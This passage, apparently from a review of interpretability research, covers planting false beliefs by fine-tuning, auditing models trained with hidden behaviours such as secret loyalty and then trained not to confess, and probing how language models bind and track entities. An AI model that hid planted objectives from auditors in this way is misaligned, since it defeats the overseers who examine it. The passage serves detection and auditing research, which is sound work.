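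*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 claims, most of them in Llama 3.3 70B. The tests checked whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it defended the claim under pressure, and whether its activations resembled those for real knowledge. For instance, a model that had learned to believe cakes bake at 450 °F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven.

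Fine-tuning a model on documents often produced beliefs that passed all three tests, while putting the claim in the prompt produced beliefs that the model abandoned under pressure. But the fine-tuned beliefs were brittle when a claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, yet could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. No single label for whether the model believes the law fits both responses.

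*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tries to combine the two methods by training a model on documents that treat any facts in a marked part of the prompt as true. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the model still dropped the beliefs when a user argued against them over several turns.

Using planted beliefs as ground truth for evaluating a probe can also be circular, because Slocum and colleagues use linear probes as one of their tests of belief. To avoid this, a researcher would have to establish the beliefs from behaviour alone.

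Researchers have also planted objectives and habits. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) did this, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess.

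An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour, and another language model checked whether any guess was correct. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many text openings for the target model to continue.

These scores depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on models trained with documents and the weaker of two methods for preventing confessions. On models trained with example conversations and the stronger method, the same tool did little better than ordinary chat. Tools that use the model's activations raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easier, document-trained group, but made almost no difference on models trained with conversations.

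A tool can therefore look good because planting a claim in the model left traces that are easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes such traces. Training on fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced them, but also affected how far the model adopted the planted claim.

It is also uncertain whether these models have objectives at all. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to play a fictitious model called PRISM-4, so the problem of role-play applies here too. In their tests, the trained models behaved as intended more often than the original model did. Smith and colleagues caution that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes. *Did you lie?* raises a related concern that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about, and its own tests provide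 further evidence for this.

### Board games as an answer key

Labels are an even bigger problem for methods that search for concepts without being told what to look for. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Spies and colleagues used on maze transformers, approximates an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few learned directions:

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*) *d*ᵢ

Each *d*ᵢ is the direction for one feature, *f*ᵢ(*x*) is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant vector. For a general language model, nobody has a list of the features that a good autoencoder should find.

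Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, therefore studied transformers trained on lists of Othello or chess moves, including Li and colleagues' Othello-GPT. A program can check whether a property such as "there is a knight on f3" is true of any given board, which provides correct labels.

They scored autoencoders on coverage and reconstruction. For coverage, they found the single feature that best predicted each property and averaged the F1 scores. For reconstruction, they collected every feature that, when active, correctly indicated a given property at least 95 per cent of the time. They then marked the property as present whenever any of these features was active, and compared the resulting board with the real one.

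| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The reconstruction scores are much higher than the coverage scores because several narrow features can together capture one property. For example, one feature might be active on half of the boards where D5 is mine and another on the other half, with neither active elsewhere. Each has an F1 of 0.67, so coverage for this property is 0.67, but together they identify every board where D5 is mine. Although the program's labels are exact, the features an autoencoder learns may not divide up the board as the researchers do.

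Board scores, which rely on the answer key, also showed a difference that the usual measures missed. Autoencoders with 8,192 features had better board scores than those with 4,096, but they looked no better when judged by how many features were active and how well the network worked with the approximated activations.

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the properties themselves and that their scores apply only to these games. An autoencoder that finds knights and discs may not find beliefs or goals. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders were of little help to the investigator, although this may also reflect how the investigator used them.

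### Exact labels for text

Some concepts can be labeled reliably even when a model works with tokens. A program can compute the digit to carry when a model adds 47 and 38. It can also run code and record the value of each variable after each line, or find the bracket that closes an open one. Researchers rely on people to annotate the grammar of ordinary sentences. These annotations are less exact, but they don't require an opinion about what the model believes.

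Factual statements also have reliable labels. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their successful probe on statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the symbols of chemical elements, all of which anyone can look up. But these labels describe the statements rather than the model, which may be wrong about a fact or may never have learned it.

To label a model's beliefs, von Klinski and colleagues asked it each question five times in its ordinary role as an assistant, and discarded questions where its answer did not match the facts. They treat what the model consistently says in this setting as its default belief. Other researchers may reject this definition of belief, but they can repeat the procedure and check the labels.

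The Sokoban labels depend on a similar choice, because they record what the agent later did rather than what it had planned. A researcher could define concepts for a language model in the same way, such as whether it will delete a file before a task ends or whether its next answer will contain a wrong sum. Smith and colleagues think specific, observable targets like these may be far more tractable than strategic deception. However, a label for wrong sums would not distinguish a lie from a mistake.

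## Finding and editing a concept in a sequence of tokens

The sentence "Ann has the key, Bo has the map" is easy to label because it states who has what. The difficulty is knowing where in the network to look. In Sokoban, a question about a square identifies the position to read, but asking who has the key doesn't point to any part of a language model.

The tokens that name the people and objects are the obvious places to probe for a concept. In models like GPT-OSS-20B, each token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a probe there could not find information that only later tokens supply.

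| Token | What its vector could hold |
|---|---|
| "Ann" | Ann, but nothing about the key, which comes later |
| "key" | The key, and the fact that Ann has it |
| "map" | The map, the fact that Bo has it, and the fact that Ann has the key |
| Final full stop | Any of these facts, or none of them |

A probe at the token "key" will detect the key almost perfectly, because the token is the word itself, but this doesn't show who holds the key. "Ann has the key, Bo has the map" and "Bo has the key, Ann has the map" contain the same words, so a probe that only detects words will give the same answer for both sentences and be wrong about one of them.

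The same problem arises at the final token. If its vector were the sum of one vector for each word, the two sentences would produce identical sums, and no probe, however complex, could tell them apart. To answer questions about the sentence, the model has to represent which name goes with which object (called binding).

### Why a token is not an address

If the model binds Ann to the key at the token "key", attention can copy that fact to the comma, to "map" and to the full stop. A researcher who erases it at one of these tokens may see no change in the model's answers, because the other copies remain. The vector at the full stop may also hold facts about both people, so replacing all of it would change more than the researcher intended.

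Rewording a sentence can also change which token's vector holds the fact. In "The key is with Ann", the name comes after the object, so "Ann" is the first token whose vector could hold the whole fact. A probe trained to read the owner from the vector at "key" would fail here, because the model hasn't processed the owner's name by that point.

Facts that change are even harder to track. If the text continues "Ann gives it to Bo", the vector at "key" does not change, because it cannot depend on later words. A Sokoban agent computes new activations for every square at each step, so the latest information about a square can always appear at the same position. In a language model, the outdated fact remains at the earlier token, and the model must either store the new fact at a later token or work it out when a question requires it.

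### Reading facts at the words that name things

Early work on this problem used models without that restriction. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) studied BART and T5, whose encoders read a text in both directions, so the vector at an early word can reflect what happens later.

In the first set of texts, called Alchemy, a list of the contents of several beakers comes before instructions to pour, drain or mix them. A linear probe was given a model's activations at the words that first described a beaker, and predicted what that beaker held at the end. With T5, the probe was correct for 75.5 per cent of beakers, while assuming that nothing had changed was correct for 62.7 per cent. The probe got every beaker right in only 14.3 per cent of cases.

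The information was in the expected place. When the probe read a different beaker's description, it did barely better than always guessing the most common final contents. But in TextWorld, a text adventure game with rooms, containers and objects, it made little difference whose mentions the probe read. It was right about 94.6 per cent of entities when it read their own mentions and 93.2 per cent when it read another entity's. Evidently, the words that name a thing are a much better guide to where information about it is found in some kinds of text than in others. Which mention the probe read also mattered. In TextWorld, the last mention of each entity gave the complete state in 58.6 per cent of cases, and the first in 51.5 per cent.

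Li, Nye and Andreas then edited T5's representation of the beakers. They took two texts with the same initial contents. The first text ended by emptying the first beaker, and the second by emptying the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first, to represent two empty beakers. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75.4 per cent of the time after the edit, compared with 37.9 and 29.1 per cent for the two unedited texts. Many instructions could follow, but a program can rule out any that use an empty beaker.

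### Markers that tie a name to a fact

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found a more general way to tell which facts belong together. They gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model short texts about two people, stating for example that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. They then asked it which city each person lived in.

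They proposed that the model adds a marker to each name and each country, according to which pair it belongs to. For pair number *k*,

*h*(name) = *f*(name) + *a*ₖ

*h*(country) = *g*(country) + *b*ₖ

Here *f* and *g* give the vectors for the words themselves, and *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the markers. To answer a question about Alice, the model searches for the country whose marker matches hers. In the sentence about Ann and Bo, "Ann" and "key" would carry the markers for the first pair, and "Bo" and "map" would carry those for the second.

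To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country markers by averaging over 500 samples with varying names and countries, so that the words themselves cancelled out. They then swapped the markers:

*h*′(France) = *h*(France) + (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

*h*′(Thailand) = *h*(Thailand) − (*b*₂ − *b*₁)

The words are unchanged, but France now has the marker that matches Bob. The table shows how often the model still preferred the answer that fitted the original text.

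| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the country markers | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the name markers | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

With only one set of markers swapped, the model almost never picked the original answer. A confused model would still have picked it about half the time, so the edits reversed the pairs. Swapping both sets restored the original answers, which would be hard to explain if each edit only damaged the model.

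Transformers encode each token's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered this information so that the two names traded places, the model's answers hardly changed. The link between a name and a country therefore depends on matching markers rather than on the tokens' positions. To find out who has an object, researchers have to find the object's marker and then search for the name that matches it.

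The search has to be wider than the equations suggest, because information about a name also appeared at the token after it. The edits therefore had to cover both tokens, at every layer. Markers estimated from one kind of text also worked on another, to varying degrees. With three pairs, the model answered questions about capitals correctly 88 per cent of the time using markers from similar texts, compared with 33 per cent by chance. The figure was 80 per cent with markers from texts about fruit, 71 per cent with coloured shapes and 47 per cent with short biographies. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

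### From markers to whole statements

In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) used this matching to read complete statements from Tulu-2-13B, a model based on Llama 2. Each text describes two people and gives each person's country, occupation and favourite food.

Their method first runs four linear probes at every token, one each for names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe gives either a particular value, such as "Laos", or "none". The method then compares every country, occupation and food it finds with every name, using

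*d*(*s*, *t*) = *z*ₛᵀ*US*²*U*ᵀ*z*ₜ

where *z*ₛ and *z*ₜ are the activation vectors at two tokens. The matrix *U* picks out 50 directions from a space of 5,120 dimensions, and *S* weights them. Each fact goes to the name with the highest score. Applied to Ann and Bo, the method would find two names and two objects and, if the scores were right, return "Ann has the key" and "Bo has the map".

To find the 50 directions, Feng and colleagues moved the two pairs' markers to their midpoint, which left the model guessing between two answers. They then calculated which small changes to a name and a country together would best restore the right answer. This method relies on the model's own behaviour, so it doesn't need a probe, which might pick up something else.

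The researchers trained the probes on texts made from simple templates and tested them on the same facts rewritten as short stories and then translated into Spanish. For comparison, they asked the model directly about each fact. The overlap score is the number of statements in both the decoded and correct lists, divided by the number in either.

| Text | Probes, all six facts right | Probes, overlap | Direct questions, all six right | Direct questions, overlap |
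|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |

Replacing the 50 directions with random ones lowered the overlap on templates to 0.33, and the method never got all six facts right. A list with three correct statements and three wrong ones has this overlap, 3/9, and assigning every fact to the same person would produce such a list. The probes could still find the words, but the method could no longer determine whom they described.

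The probes also worked when the model's answers were wrong. Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the templates. Direct questions then recovered all six facts in 7 per cent of texts, while the probes did so in 98 per cent. This shows that a probe can recover facts from the text that the model's answers no longer convey. It doesn't show that the model was being deceptive, because it may simply have followed the instruction.

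### When the facts change

None of these two-person texts describes a change, so the model never has to replace one fact with another. State tracking is the task of working out the current situation from a series of changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) defines it as combining a sequence of operations from a finite set into a single operation. A program can compute that operation exactly, so the labels remain reliable, but it is harder to predict where in the sequence to find the current state.

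Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements and give the current order after each one. We might expect the model to update the order one step at a time. The probes and patching experiments instead fitted a method in which each layer doubles the number of rearrangements it has combined. After eight rearrangements, *a*₁ to *a*₈, the vector at the last token would hold

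layer 1: *a*₇*a*₈

layer 2: *a*₅*a*₆*a*₇*a*₈

layer 3: *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃*a*₄*a*₅*a*₆*a*₇*a*₈

Only the third layer has the complete result, which determines the current order. Computing the result after 64 rearrangements would take six layers. In this idealised version, the result is always found at the latest token, but the layer where it appears depends on the length of the sequence.

Some models also used a shortcut, in which they first worked out whether the number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then computed which of the remaining orders was correct. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different methods. A layer that works for a probe in one model may therefore not work in another with the same architecture.

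Li, Guo and Andreas left open whether language models track events in ordinary text this way. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the models they studied do not. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

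The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe on the final "the". One predicted which box, if any, held each object. For objects mentioned in the text, it was right less than 30 per cent of the time in CodeLlama-13B, against about 12 per cent by chance. The other predicted only whether each object was in the box that the last sentence asked about, and was right nearly 90 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent by chance. At that token, the model represented the contents of the box in question but had no readable list for all seven. If the model updated the box's contents step by step, earlier layers should represent its earlier contents, but the researchers did not find them there.

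By contrast, Othello-GPT represents the whole board at the latest token. This may be because its training requires it to predict a legal move after every token, and any part of the board may affect which moves are legal. Li, Guo and Andreas likewise trained their models to give the full order after every rearrangement. A general language model often doesn't need to work out a box's contents until the text shows which box matters, because it can then use attention to retrieve them from the earlier text. Tang and colleagues suggest that naming each object in the instructions makes this retrieval easier. The network may therefore have no representation of Box 4's current contents for a researcher to find until someone asks about that box.

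### Reading in one place and editing in another

A probe may work at a token where an edit does not. Tang and colleagues examined how CodeLlama-13B handles instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". They trained probes to distinguish objects in a box from objects that the text had removed and objects that had never been there. The probes worked at both the object and the box number, and slightly better at the box number. But when the researchers erased the directions the probes used, only the edit at the object made the model list the jar again.

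The result suggests that the model marks the jar as gone without using the information about which box it came from. The box number seems a more sensible place for that mark, because its vector can combine the object with the box. Ordinary tests don't detect whether a model ignores the box, because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote texts in which Box 0 and Box 3 each contain a pill, removed the pill from Box 0 and asked about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the pill in 56 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 27 per cent.

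Erasing the mark in the best single layer restored the pill to the answer in 73 per cent of the smaller model's failures and 74 per cent of the larger one's. This is good evidence that the mark caused the errors, although choosing the best layer afterwards makes the edit look somewhat more reliable than it is. The edit was less useful when an object was removed and then put in another box. CodeLlama-13B left out the object in 62 per cent of these cases, and the edit repaired only 24 per cent of those failures. The model must also track which instruction came later, and erasing the mark does not fix errors in that.

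A similar mismatch was already known for facts that models learn in training. Researchers had located these facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores normal activations in a run on a corrupted input. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported that the tracing results did not help in choosing which layer's weights to edit to replace a fact. In one variant of the editing task, tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

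This result doesn't carry over directly to the contents of a box, which are in the activations, because these facts are in the weights. But the same reasoning applies to both. Tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover an answer, while an edit has to override whatever the rest of the network contributes. An edit may therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't normally supply the fact, or fail in a layer that does, because another copy of the fact survives. Something similar may have happened in the text mazes, where patching a single layer never changed GPT-OSS-20B's move.

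### Edits with and without a right answer

To check whether an edit worked, a researcher needs to know what the network should predict afterwards. In Othello, the rules determine every legal move from a given board. Lee and colleagues used only edits that produced a possible board and changed the set of legal moves. They counted a move as predicted if the network gave it a probability above 1 per cent, so a program could count every error.

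When we edit a language model's internal state so that Bo has Ann's key, we can predict less about its output. The answer to "Who has the key?" should change from "Ann" to "Bo", and a program can check that. But if the model continues the story, "Bo opened the door" and "Ann asked for the key back" would both fit. The beaker experiment is in between, because the edit rules out some continuations but leaves more than one possible.

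Adding a direction for "honesty" rules out much less. Suppose someone asks a model whether their novel is any good, and a researcher adds this direction while the model replies. An honest reply could be kind or harsh, long or short, and could praise the dialogue or criticise the plot. No program can list the correct replies, so a person or another language model has to judge the reply the model gives. The judge may mistake bluntness for honesty, or give a higher score because the reply contains the words "to be honest".

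The researcher also has to measure side effects. An edit strong enough to change the tone of every reply may make the text less fluent or the model worse at arithmetic. Reporting only the strength with the highest honesty score would hide this, so the researcher needs to report scores for honesty, fluency and unrelated tasks together across a range of strengths. Repeating the edit with a random direction of the same length shows how much any disturbance changes the scores. It is also useful to compare the edit with an ordinary instruction to be honest. An edit that works no better than the instruction may have little practical value, even if it reveals something about the network.

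Questions with known answers make the test more exact. The researcher could choose questions that the model normally answers correctly but answers falsely under pressure from the user, and check whether the edit restores the correct answers. Half of the questions should have the answer "yes" and half "no", since otherwise an edit that only made the model more likely to say "no" could look like an improvement. The test would still cover only one kind of honesty, and even after a good result we would not know how the model judges the novel.

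### How far the clean cases extend

Clean targets are not limited to networks with a grid, since some targets in language models also meet all three requirements. If a text says that Alice lives in France, the text supplies the label, the tokens for the name and the country are good places to look, and swapping their markers should change the answer to a particular question. Feng and Steinhardt showed that the swap works almost perfectly with two people.

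The method for reading such facts handles only a small part of what ordinary text can express. Feng and colleagues' probes choose from lists of 14 to 60 values and infer the relation from the type of word. Any food counts as something the person likes to eat, so "Carol hates apples" would probably come out as "Carol likes to eat apples". With three people, the similarity score did not clearly separate the second from the third, although swapping the markers still worked. The researchers concluded that the method may be too noisy for texts with more than two people.

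A model can also represent a fact differently from how the text states it. In another test, Feng and colleagues described two people whose genders either matched or contradicted stereotypes about their jobs. Both the model's answers and the similarity scores were more accurate when the text matched the stereotype, though the scores were less biased than the answers. When the method links a chief executive to "male" in a text that says otherwise, it may have correctly read the model's mistake.

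Many useful facts are never stated in the text. For example, "Ann locked the door behind her" suggests that she has the key, but there is no "key" token whose marker could match Ann's. Whether a model believes its own answer is even harder to locate, because the text may contain no words for that belief.
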